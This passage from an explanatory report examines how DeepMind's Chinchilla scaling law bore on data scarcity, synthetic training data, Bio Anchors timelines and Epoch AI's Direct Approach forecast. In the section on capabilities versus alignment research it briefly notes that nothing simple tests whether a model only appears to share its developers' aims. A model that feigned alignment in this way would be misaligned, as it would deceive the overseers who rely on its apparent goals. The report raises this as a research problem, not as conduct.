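In 2022, a commenter under Nardo's post predicted that developers would get around the limit by having models generate data and checking it before training on it. Epoch AI's researchers also thought this was one of the most promising solutions, though they called the evidence mixed. They were concerned about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing.

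The most common approach today is rephrasing. A model rewrites existing web pages, for example in a clearer style, so the facts still come from people. The data company DatologyAI reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its rephrased text trains models up to 7.7 times faster than ordinary web data. DatologyAI sells such data, but a larger study found a similar benefit under some conditions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers more than 1,000 models:

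- Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary web text.
- A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster, when there was plenty of data.
- Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch showed signs of model collapse, but rephrased text did not.

Developers already generate synthetic training text on a large scale. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's models, more than twice nostalgebraist's estimate of all the available text. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rephrased web text. Arcee drew Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, so around two fifths of them may have been synthetic. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) goes further and describes training the generator itself to produce text that is faithful to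 its human source and useful to the model being trained.

Rephrasing still needs human text to start from. Reinforcement learning depends less on such text, because a program can check the model's answers. Villalobos and colleagues cite DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned entirely from synthetic geometry problems. Models can practice almost without limit where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. The researchers were much less sure that this would work for ordinary writing. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for more text but doesn't remove it, because models are still pretrained on text first.

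### Would scarcity slow AI down?

People worried about AI risk could have welcomed a shortage of text, since it might give them more time. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave a 10% chance that scaling would stall for this reason.

Progress has not stalled so far. The dates implied by nostalgebraist's total and Epoch AI's first paper have both passed, and developers responded much as Epoch AI had expected, by putting more effort into filtering, repetition and synthetic data. Scarcity has probably made progress more expensive, but without figures from the leading companies, it is hard to say whether it has also slowed progress. Epoch AI's revised range only began in 2026, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Anyone relying on a data shortage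 to delay progress would be relying on several lines of research all failing.

### Who would gain from private data

Nardo argued that once public text ran out, the advantage would go to whoever held private text. Facebook, Google and Apple would gain, while OpenAI, DeepMind and the volunteer research group EleutherAI would lose. Among governments, those most willing to seize their citizens' data would do best, so China would gain on the European Union. (A commenter objected to DeepMind's place on the list, since it had the same owner as Google. Nardo replied that little information seemed to pass between them.)

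There isn't much sign of this yet. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra used about the same amount of training compute, so a lack of private data evidently did not keep OpenAI from training at that scale. Arcee, which has no social network or search engine, bought its data and still trained on more tokens than Meta used for Llama 3.

Chinese developers have the four largest token counts in the earlier table, but most leading American companies keep theirs secret. None of the evidence here suggests that the Chinese totals depend on seized data.

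The argument may still apply to a newer kind of private data, users' conversations with AI products. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Companies with many users can see what those users ask for and where the answers fail, but their competitors can't. This favours companies with popular AI products, which are not quite the companies Nardo had in mind.

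### Data as a point of control

Nardo also saw reason for hope, because data scarcity might make it easier to coordinate on AI governance. Only about a dozen organisations had very large private collections of text, they all knew of each other, and a small group can usually reach agreement more easily than a large one.

This depends on private text being necessary, and the work on repetition and synthetic data suggests it isn't. Text would also be harder to control than chips, because anyone with a copy can make another. The European Union bases its threshold for systemic risk on training compute, and a developer can reach it with repeated or synthetic tokens as well as new ones. Privacy law may limit which text companies can use, but it protects the people who wrote the text and does little to limit what a model can do.

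### Capabilities research before alignment research

Nardo's most worrying suggestion was that AI would master tasks with plenty of data sooner than tasks with little. Far more has been written about making AI more capable than about alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. So AI might speed up capabilities research before it could help much with alignment, and people hoping for that help would get it too late. Nardo proposed expanding the alignment literature and collecting it into a training dataset.

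The general claim seems right, although the amount of existing text now matters less than Nardo expected. Nardo's example was that a developer can generate endless exercises in elementary mathematics but not in high-school biology. Reinforcement learning widens the gap between such subjects because it works best where a program can check the answer.

That gives a different reason for the same worry about alignment. A capabilities researcher can often check an idea by training a small model and measuring its loss or its score on a test. Some alignment work is just as easy to measure, but there is no simple test for whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, or whether it only appears to share its developers' aims. More alignment papers would add to a model's training data, but they wouldn't provide those tests.

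## Did it make transformative AI look nearer or further away?

Chinchilla made many people in AI safety expect powerful AI sooner, since DeepMind had got a better model from the same compute. But the best-known forecasting model of the time, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, gave a later date when forecasters put DeepMind's scaling rule into it. The conclusions differ because most people were considering how much compute it takes to reach a given level of ability, while Bio Anchors estimates how much it takes to train a model of a given size.

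### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

Cotra wrote a report on when someone would first build transformative AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined the term more precisely as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. The report was long and technical, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that a "small cottage industry" had grown up to summarise it.

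Cotra's model compares the compute that developers will be able to afford each year with the compute that transformative AI would need. Nobody knew the second number, so Cotra estimated it from several biological comparisons, called anchors. One is all the computation done by animal brains over evolution, and another is the computation done by one human brain as it grows up. The estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude, and Cotra combined them in a weighted average. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* later criticised the model for its many free variables and wide range.

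Chinchilla affects the anchors that treat transformative AI as a neural network the size of a brain. Cotra calculated their training compute in three steps:

- Estimate how much computation the brain does each second, and assume that the model needs about as much to run. This fixes its number of parameters, N.
- Use a scaling law to estimate how many training examples, D, a model of that size needs.
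- Multiply by the length of each example, H, which Cotra called the effective horizon.

Training compute is then proportional to N × D × H. A language model gets feedback on every token, which corresponds to about a second of human reading. A model learning to run experiments might have to work for hours or days before getting feedback on whether it had succeeded, so each example would take far more compute. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. The short horizons ran from one second to about 1,000 seconds.

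For the second step, Cotra assumed that D grows as N^0.8, based largely on the work of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Under the exponents in their loss formulas, text must grow as N^(0.076/0.095), or N^0.8, for the loss from limited text to fall at the same rate as the loss from limited model size.

Bio Anchors had always assumed that very large models would need a lot of data, whereas OpenAI's advice on dividing a compute budget had data growing only as N^0.37, where N is the number of parameters. DeepMind's result was therefore a smaller correction to Bio Anchors than to how developers were training their models.

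### Ten times more compute

In March 2022, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment, worked out what the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues meant for Bio Anchors. For a model N times larger than current ones, training compute grows as N × N^0.8, or N^1.8, if data grows as N^0.8, but as N² if data grows in proportion to N, as DeepMind found. The new compute estimate is therefore higher by a factor of N^0.2.

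| Size relative to current models | Compute needed, Cotra's rule | Compute needed, DeepMind's rule | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 63 times | 100 times | 1.6-fold |
| 1,000 times | 250,000 times | 1 million times | 4-fold |
| 100,000 times | 1 billion times | 10 billion times | 10-fold |

The commenter used the last row as an example and concluded that anyone who put weight on these anchors would expect transformative AI "a few years" later.

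That seems right given Cotra's other assumptions. According to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), effective compute in the model grew about 3.6-fold a year, counting both physical compute and better methods. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 1.8 years. But part of that growth comes from higher spending, which companies can't keep raising that quickly forever. Cotra expected the compute available per dollar to double about every two and a half years and methods to become about 30% more efficient each year. Those two sources alone would produce a tenfold increase in a little over four years.

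### Waiting for a size or waiting for an ability

Someone in the thread replied that the result should shorten timelines overall. DeepMind had shown that the earlier way of scaling was inefficient, so developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. Another commenter thought this would offset the delay only if Chinchilla amounted to several years of progress beyond what people already expected, which seemed too much.

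nostalgebraist explained why the two answers conflicted. The discovery ought to bring the real date forward, unless developers ran short of data. But the number of parameters in Bio Anchors is fixed, because it comes from the amount of computation the brain does. The model is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'", in nostalgebraist's words, and takes no account of how much better smaller models become in the meantime. Some efficiency gains therefore push its date back.

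A compute-optimal model of Gopher's size would need about 17 times Gopher's compute, so a forecaster waiting for a well-trained model of that size would conclude that it was further away than it had seemed. But by Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's formula, a developer could reach Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so a forecaster waiting for that loss would conclude that it was closer.

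A forecaster using Bio Anchors can accommodate the second view by lowering the estimate of how many parameters transformative AI needs, as a commenter in the thread suggested. However, DeepMind's paper doesn't show how far to lower it, because nobody knows what loss a transformative model would have.

Some people thought the direction of the evidence was clear without such an adjustment. A commenter on a later post by Cotra argued that developers could still use OpenAI's recipe, so discovering a better one could only bring transformative AI closer. This would be right if DeepMind had only found a better recipe, but it had also corrected a belief about how well models do with a given amount of data. A forecaster who had expected a brain-sized model to work well with N^0.8 data therefore had some reason to become less optimistic about that model.

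Nardo looked at this possibility in September 2022 by comparing the losses that the two laboratories' formulas predict. DeepMind's formula predicts a higher loss for most combinations of parameters and tokens, including very large ones. At face value, this is bad news for anyone hoping for rapid progress, but Nardo did not think the comparison could be read that way because OpenAI's formula has no irreducible loss. It therefore predicts that a large enough model with enough text would make no errors, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable.

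The size of the delay was also uncertain. nostalgebraist checked the original report and found that Cotra had allowed for a broad range of exponents and put substantial weight on data growing in proportion to model size or faster. DeepMind's result ruled out some of the more optimistic values but did not contradict the model as a whole, and nostalgebraist decided it mattered less than it had first seemed.

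### Is the human brain undertrained?

The neural-network anchors assume transformative AI must be about as large as a brain. Matthew Barnett and others used DeepMind's result to question this. If Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, evolution might similarly have made the human brain too large for the amount of data a person receives. A much smaller model with enough data could then match a human.

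Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought this was a reasonable argument and gave a reason why evolution might have favoured large, undertrained brains. Doubling a neural network's size takes as much extra compute as doubling its data. For an animal, a brain twice as large needs more food, but twice as much experience requires a childhood twice as long, which leaves more time to die before having children. The longer childhood is plausibly a much bigger disadvantage.

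If we count only words, the brain gets very little data for its size. A person who takes in 100,000 words a day for 50 years, at two tokens a word, as Nardo assumed, takes in 3.65 billion tokens. One commenter estimated that the brain is equivalent to 10 trillion parameters, which would give it about 0.0004 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.1 for Gopher.

Shah's main objection was that brains may learn by better methods than artificial networks do, and so follow a different scaling law. DeepMind's own formula suggests that he was right to worry about this. With Epoch AI's constants, a model with 10 trillion parameters and 3.65 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 2.49. A model with only 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would have nearly the same loss, 2.53. People can do far more than a billion-parameter language model, so either they learn much more from each word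 or loss is a poor way to compare them with such models. (The calculation also takes the formula far beyond the data behind it.)

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, objected more generally that the total computation spent on learning predicts ability fairly well, whether it goes into a large network or a long training run. He estimated that a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10²³ operations (10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second). GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, though Cannell thought GPT-3 was equivalent to at most a tenth of a brain, roughly the parts that handle language.

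Cannell accepted that a smaller model could learn the same skills if it trained for longer, but he argued that it would be slower to learn anything new. He considered learning speed the most important part of human intelligence, so he thought the smaller model could not adequately replace a brain-sized one. He also pointed out that people learn from a carefully ordered curriculum, while language models read internet text in random order. DeepMind's ratio of tokens to parameters might not apply to a different kind of network with better data.

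Much of this disagreement is about what counts as data. A commenter asked how Cannell could call people efficient learners if their senses take in about 10⁶ bits per second, or 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 30. That is over 160 times as much as GPT-3's training text, which holds at most 6 × 10¹² bits, assuming no more than 20 bits per token. Cannell replied that most sensory information is repetitive, and that the more valuable part, language, is only about 10¹⁰ bits. If only language is counted, GPT-3 had hundreds of times more data than a person.

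Another commenter thought evolution should count as part of the brain's training, like the pretraining of a language model. On this view, the brain has had an immense amount of data, and evolution has restricted the brain's size instead, which would reverse the original argument. But Cannell thought the genome was much too small to pass on most of what a brain knows.

Developments since then give some support to each side. None of the open models in the earlier table has more than about 1.6 trillion parameters, and Alexander noted in February 2026 that AI systems were starting to handle tasks that take people hours. A lot of human work therefore seems not to require a 10-trillion-parameter network, although the leading companies keep their models' sizes secret. But those open models trained on thousands of times as many tokens as a person hears or reads, which is consistent with Barnett's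 suggestion that data can make up for size and with Cannell's view that people learn far more efficiently.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022, five months after DeepMind's paper, Cotra published revised forecasts. They were much earlier than those of 2020:

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% chance | 2036 | 2030 |
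| 50% chance | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% chance | about 2064 | about 2050 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |

Chinchilla was not among Cotra's reasons for shortening her timelines. She listed it among the considerations that pushed the other way. Her report had fixed the size of the model and used a scaling law to find the data, she explained, so the lesson was that such a model needed more data than she had thought. This was the same reasoning as in the Alignment Forum thread. She judged the reasons for expecting an earlier date to be a lot stronger overall, and gave them roughly in order of importance:

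- AI might transform the world by automating AI research alone, without first being able to do nearly everything that a remote worker can.
- Such an AI might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, so training on short tasks could be enough.
- Simply scaling language models up to about the size of a brain might work, and deserved some weight as a separate possibility.
- Profits from early AI products would attract more investment, and AI could help with its own development.
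- Deep learning had continued to improve with scale.
- Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.
- Compute in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

The last of these would by itself cancel the tenfold increase in the Alignment Forum example. Cotra listed it last, which suggests that Chinchilla mattered little to the overall result. Her most important reasons concerned what transformative AI would have to do, and DeepMind's experiments had no bearing on that. She also said that most of the changes came more from further thought and discussion than from events in the world.

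One commenter on the post disputed her treatment of Chinchilla, saying it was strange that learning how to scale models more efficiently should make anyone expect a longer wait. The commenter thought this showed that she relied too heavily on Bio Anchors, and that existing scaling laws were an unreliable guide anyway, since brains evidently follow different ones and future AI systems probably would too. Another commenter defended the approach, provided that the brain is close to the best balance of size and experience. In that case, learning that a model of the brain's size needs more data should push the expected date of transformative AI back. The defense therefore depends on whether brains are undertrained.

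Data was also a practical worry. A commenter noted that the median model in Bio Anchors would need 22 trillion training examples, about seven times nostalgebraist's estimate of all the available text, and that DeepMind's rule would raise that number. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have since passed 22 trillion, so that amount no longer looks out of reach, though DeepMind's rule would require far more for a model as large as a brain.

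### The benchmark forecasts

Cotra counted Chinchilla's scaling law as a reason for longer timelines, but the model's test scores were presumably part of her evidence for shorter ones. Its 67.6% on MMLU in March 2022 was above the forecast for June 2023. If scores had risen steadily at the rate the forecasters expected, the best model would not have reached 67.6% until early 2024, almost two years after Chinchilla did.

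The compute-optimal result accounts for only part of that lead, since Gopher had already reached the level that forecasters had predicted for around the end of 2022.

A commenter on Cotra's post thought such results were little evidence of how quickly researchers were having new ideas. They attributed the surprising scores on MMLU and the mathematics test MATH to massive compute applied to fairly simple methods that mostly weren't new. This is only partly true of Chinchilla. Its method was simple, but it used about the same compute as Gopher, so extra compute doesn't explain its higher scores.

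The missed forecast's implications for transformative AI are less clear. A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without being able to carry out a research project. The forecasters also had little past data, because the test was less than two years old. The result was better evidence that people were underestimating the speed of progress than that transformative AI would arrive by any particular date.

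### Nardo's trends

A month after Cotra's update, Nardo tried to list every way Chinchilla should change a forecast. Nardo wrote the analysis during a six-hour paid work trial with Epoch AI, so it is more a set of suggestions than a finished model.

It starts from the dataset of 45 language models mentioned earlier. Nardo fitted straight lines to the logarithms of their parameter and token counts and then asked how each would have grown if developers had followed one of the two scaling laws exactly, with the same growth in compute:

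| | Parameters, growth per year | Tokens, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's law | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| What developers did | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| DeepMind's law | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |

Nardo predicted that developers would switch to DeepMind's law, so new models would suddenly shrink and then grow more slowly, while the amount of training text would suddenly rise. This broadly happened, although overtraining took both changes much further than Nardo expected. Parameter counts would have misled forecasters who used them to measure progress. An earlier forecast by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues had extrapolated the growth in parameters, partly because OpenAI's law made size seem important.

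These growth rates matter for any forecast based on when AI will match some biological quantity. In Nardo's simplified version of Bio Anchors, transformative AI arrives when models have as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Under DeepMind's law, parameter counts grow more slowly, so that date is later. A forecaster could equally well use the amount of data as the anchor, in which case the same law makes the date earlier.

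Nardo's equations can give dates for both versions. The table uses a commenter's suggestion of 10 trillion parameters for the brain and Nardo's rough figure of 146 trillion tokens for the experience of a human's ancestors over 2 million years.

| Trend | 10 trillion parameters | 146 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's law | mid-2025 | early 2036 |
| What developers did | early 2027 | early 2030 |
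| DeepMind's law | mid-2029 | late 2027 |

Using DeepMind's law instead of the developers' actual trend delays the first milestone by about two and a half years and advances the second by a little over two years. Neither milestone gives a credible date for transformative AI, because neither is clearly connected to what a model can do. Nardo's other data anchor, the number of words one person encounters in a lifetime, was already useless because typical language models had passed its 3.65 billion tokens by 2018.

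Nardo also thought DeepMind's result made future improvements in methods more likely. Under OpenAI's law, the main obstacle was model size, and there was no reason to think existing models used their parameters badly, since the brain has far more. Under DeepMind's law, the main obstacle was data, and people learn from much less, which shows that it is possible. Nardo compared this to a friend who reaches the halfway point of a marathon in 90 minutes. If you then learn that her shoelaces have been untied, you should expect a faster finish, because she may stop and tie them.

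Commenters found the comparison too optimistic. One pointed out that nobody knew how to make a language model learn as efficiently as a person, whereas everybody knows how to tie a shoelace, and that research can be stuck for decades. Another thought that depending on new ideas might lengthen timelines, since the supply of compute was easier to predict. Cannell took the inefficiency as evidence that the existing training method could not lead to human-level AI, because it needed far too much data. Developers have since found ways to get several times more out of a fixed amount of text, as the work on repetition and weight decay shows, but no one has come close to human efficiency. They have made progress mainly by finding and generating more data.

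Nardo ranked eight implications by confidence. The most certain were that data would run out sooner, that AI would master data-rich tasks first, and that owners of private data would gain an advantage. The arguments that bear most directly on the date of transformative AI were in the last four places, with Bio Anchors and the shoelace argument at the bottom. That ordering seems sensible, because DeepMind had measured how to divide compute between model size and data, and any conclusion about dates needed further assumptions about brains or about research that hadn't been done.

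### What Bio Anchors got wrong

By 2026 most forecasters thought that Bio Anchors' date in the 2050s was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argued that its general approach had held up well, since progress had come largely from more compute and had been fairly smooth. He traced the error mainly to one number, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed. He relied on a comparison by John Crox, who had checked the model's assumptions against Epoch AI's data:

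| Growth per year | Bio Anchors | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The efficiency of methods accounts for about three quarters of the gap in the last row, measured on a logarithmic scale. An updated version of Cotra's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it.

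Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on progress in methods than on any other main part of the model. She relied chiefly on a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but can't yet measure how close they are to a transformative model. Alexander thinks the adjustment should have gone the other way. Matching AlexNet had become an easy problem, and later research found that methods improve much faster on hard ones.

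Others judge the model more harshly. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander answers such criticism by saying that the extreme anchors largely cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the predicted date. It is too early to decide between them, because nobody can check the compute requirement until someone has built such a system.

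A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested, less flatteringly, that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date. The commenter argued that if Cotra had used a higher rate of progress in methods, she might have adjusted something else to compensate, and noted that none of her 2022 revisions simply raised that rate. Alexander replied that Cotra had few numbers to choose from because very little research on the subject existed when she wrote the report.

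### Was Chinchilla an early sign?

DeepMind's result was evidence about a number that Bio Anchors had wrong, the rate at which training methods become more efficient. Cotra assumed a rate of 1.3-fold a year, at which efficiency would take about 2.6 years to double and 5.3 years to quadruple. She had posted her report in September 2020, so her rate allowed for a total improvement of only about 1.5-fold from all new methods by March 2022. Chinchilla alone exceeded that, with a gain of about twofold by Epoch AI's refit or around fourfold by DeepMind's original constants.

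Chinchilla was therefore surprising if Cotra's rate was correct, but fairly ordinary at the threefold yearly growth Epoch AI estimates. A forecaster who noticed this in 2022 would have had good reason to assume a faster rate.

But a single discovery is weak evidence of a trend, and people in 2022 could not have known that the fourfold figure was too high.

Chinchilla was perhaps more useful as a clue to why existing measurements of algorithmic progress were too low. Hernandez and Brown had measured how much compute researchers needed to match an old result. The benefit of DeepMind's recipe grows with the compute budget, so a test based on matching a small, old model would have missed most of it. Bio Anchors made a forecast about the largest training runs, where such improvements matter most.

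The structure of Cotra's model made this hard to see. DeepMind's result affected both the amount of data that a model of a given size should be trained on and the compute needed for a given ability. Cotra updated the first and got a later date. The second belonged under progress in methods, where it would have made the date earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a newer forecast that avoids the problem by basing the compute requirement on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, without fixing a model size. In that forecast, more efficient training makes the date earlier.

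Some people questioned the rate at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that methods would improve faster than Bio Anchors assumed. A commenter on Cotra's August 2022 update had heard from Sevilla that newer data pointed to the efficiency of methods doubling in about one year, and asked whether she still expected it to take two and a half.

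## How did later forecasting models use the law?

With DeepMind's formula, forecasters could predict a model's loss from a guess about future compute. They still had to work out what a model with that loss could do. Some extended the trend in past test scores, and Epoch AI tried to derive an answer from probability theory.

### A forecast for GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, the online post *GPT-4 Predictions* estimated the model's abilities from public information in four steps:

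- **Compute.** The forecaster guessed that OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months. The median came to 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's training compute.
- **Size and data.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3. The forecaster assumed 175 billion parameters again, but with 4 trillion tokens.
- **Loss.** With those numbers, DeepMind's formula gives 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122, or 1.873. GPT-3's predicted loss was 2.002.
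- **Score.** A straight line through the predicted losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models gave 78.9% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The forecaster had correctly predicted a score above the previous record of 75.2%, but GPT-4 gave over a third fewer wrong answers than predicted.

Much of the error seems to have come from underestimating compute. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, but *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.6 times the forecast. A compute-optimal model with that budget would have a predicted loss of about 1.83, and the same straight line would give about 88%.

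That is very close, but partly by luck. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Gopher 60.0%, even though their predicted losses are almost the same. The line would reach 100% at a loss of about 1.77, so it could not have stayed straight for much longer.

The forecaster was less successful at judging how big an advance GPT-4 would be. Predicted loss fell from about 2.6 for GPT-2 to 2.0 for GPT-3, but only to about 1.9 for GPT-4. The forecaster therefore concluded that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was unlikely unless new abilities appeared suddenly.

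OpenAI made its own predictions with much better information. It fitted a curve to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code. Its predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems at several difficulty levels were also mostly accurate, though OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

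### Loss as a measure of imitation

Extrapolating from past scores can't forecast abilities that no model has shown yet. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed another method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They argued that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as competent as the professional. Forecasters can use the model's loss to calculate how much text the expert would need to tell the two apart.

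Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge starts at even odds and knows exactly how likely each of them was to produce every token. If a person would have chosen the next token with probability 0.02 and the model with probability 0.01, the odds that a person wrote the text double. Each token therefore adds this amount to the logarithm of the odds:

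ln(p_human / p_model) = (−ln p_model) − (−ln p_human)

When a person wrote the text, the first term on the right averages out to the model's loss, L. The second averages out to the loss of a perfect predictor of human text, which is the irreducible loss, E. So the evidence builds up at an average rate of L − E per token. If the judge stops once the odds reach 10 to 1, then

tokens needed ≈ ln 10 / (L − E)

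This is Liu's simplified version. Barnett and Besiroglu also allow for a judge who is sometimes wrong, which lowers the number somewhat. Both versions assume that evidence builds up at about the same rate when the model is the author.

For Chinchilla, the rounded constants give L − E = 0.247, so a perfect judge would need about nine tokens to tell the model's text from human text. For Gopher, the judge would need about eight, so DeepMind's improvement in loss added fewer than two tokens.

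Human experts need many more tokens than a perfect judge to tell a model's text from human text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the ratio is fixed and call it the slowdown factor. Epoch AI polled its own staff and settled on a median of 53, with a 70% range from about 10 to 290. At a factor of 53, Chinchilla's text would pass as human for about 500 tokens.

Nobody had measured the factor properly. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Liu made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after an estimated 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. (This treats all the bots as if they were GPT-4, although the game also used other models.)

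### From text to compute

To get a compute requirement, a forecaster has to choose how long the model's work must pass as human. Epoch AI chose scientific writing, because it thought that software was most likely to transform the economy by automating science. A typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long. With a slowdown factor of 53, the calculation is:

- The model's loss above E can be at most 53 × ln 10 / 5,600, or 0.022. This is about an eleventh of Chinchilla's.
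- For a compute-optimal model, DeepMind's rounded constants give L − E = 1,071 / C^0.1535.
- Solving for C gives about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 200,000 times the estimate for GPT-4.

Doubling the length of the text multiplies the compute by about 90. The slowdown factor matters just as much, and so do the constants in the formula:

| Slowdown factor | Allowed loss above E | Compute, DeepMind's rounded constants | Compute, Epoch AI's refit |
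|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10³² |
| 53 | 0.022 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 290 | 0.119 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The bottom right figure is less than GPT-4's estimated compute, and GPT-4 could not do a scientist's job, so at least one assumption behind the figure must be wrong. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted for this kind of evidence by assigning less probability to compute requirements close to those of the largest training runs so far.

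Epoch AI used ranges for these inputs instead of single values. Its 80% range for the length of text was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the midpoint of about 21,000 would raise the middle estimate in the table from 4 × 10³⁰ to about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then moved the whole distribution closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, so that a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰. It based this correction on judgement rather than on the theory.

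Epoch AI's model then compared the requirement with projections of spending, chip prices and the efficiency of methods. Its default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. The median date was 2029, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presented this as an illustration of what current trends would imply, not as its overall view.

Liu used the same scaling law and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4's text would pass as human-written for about 150 words. Doing the same for a 4,000-word paper would take about two billion times as much compute, which Liu estimated would cost 200 years of the world's economic output. He concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. The two forecasts differ mainly because of the slowdown factor and because Liu held chip prices and training methods at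 their current levels.

The Direct Approach also assumes that developers can find enough text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 3.7 quadrillion tokens, over ten times Epoch AI's later estimate of the usable stock. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the work, called its output a conditional forecast of an upper bound. One condition is that the scaling laws continue to hold, which for the middle estimate in the table means across more than six orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla.

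### How much depends on E?

The irreducible loss, E, is especially hard to determine because no one can observe it. Researchers estimate it by extending the loss curve to infinite model size and data. DeepMind's estimate was 1.69, while Epoch AI's refit gives 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. That error is larger than the 0.022 by which a paper-writing model's loss may exceed E, so even someone who knew a model's exact loss could not tell whether it met the requirement.

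Researchers fit all the formula's constants together, so changing E changes the others too. After the refit, Chinchilla's loss above E falls from 0.247 to 0.157, and a perfect judge needs about 15 tokens instead of nine.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* put the refitted constants, a correction that supported Chinchilla's 20-to-1 ratio, into a version of Epoch AI's code. The median compute requirement for transformative AI fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. That version used different assumptions from the published forecast, so the size of the change matters more than the dates.

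The estimates based on people's opinions had even larger effects. Convergence Analysis tested these in an edition of the published forecast that had a median date of 2033:

| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| 80% range for the slowdown factor narrowed from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2039 |
| Same range set to 2–5 | 2076 |
| Text must pass as human for ten times as long | 2057 |

E also probably doesn't measure the unpredictability of English. Liu converted DeepMind's value to 0.54 bits per character and compared it with estimates from experiments in which people guessed the next letter and from programs that compress text. Most of those estimates were around 0.8. If that figure applied to DeepMind's text, E would be about 2.5 per token, and Chinchilla's predicted loss would already be well below the theoretical minimum. So E probably depends a lot on the mixture of text and how it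 is split into tokens. The value for scientific papers could be quite different.

### Does indistinguishable text imply competence?

Barnett and Besiroglu's method gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to automate science, because developers may find a way that takes less compute than imitating scientists perfectly. They did not claim that a model must be indistinguishable from a person to be competent. A Go program, for example, can be easy to recognise because it plays far better than any human.

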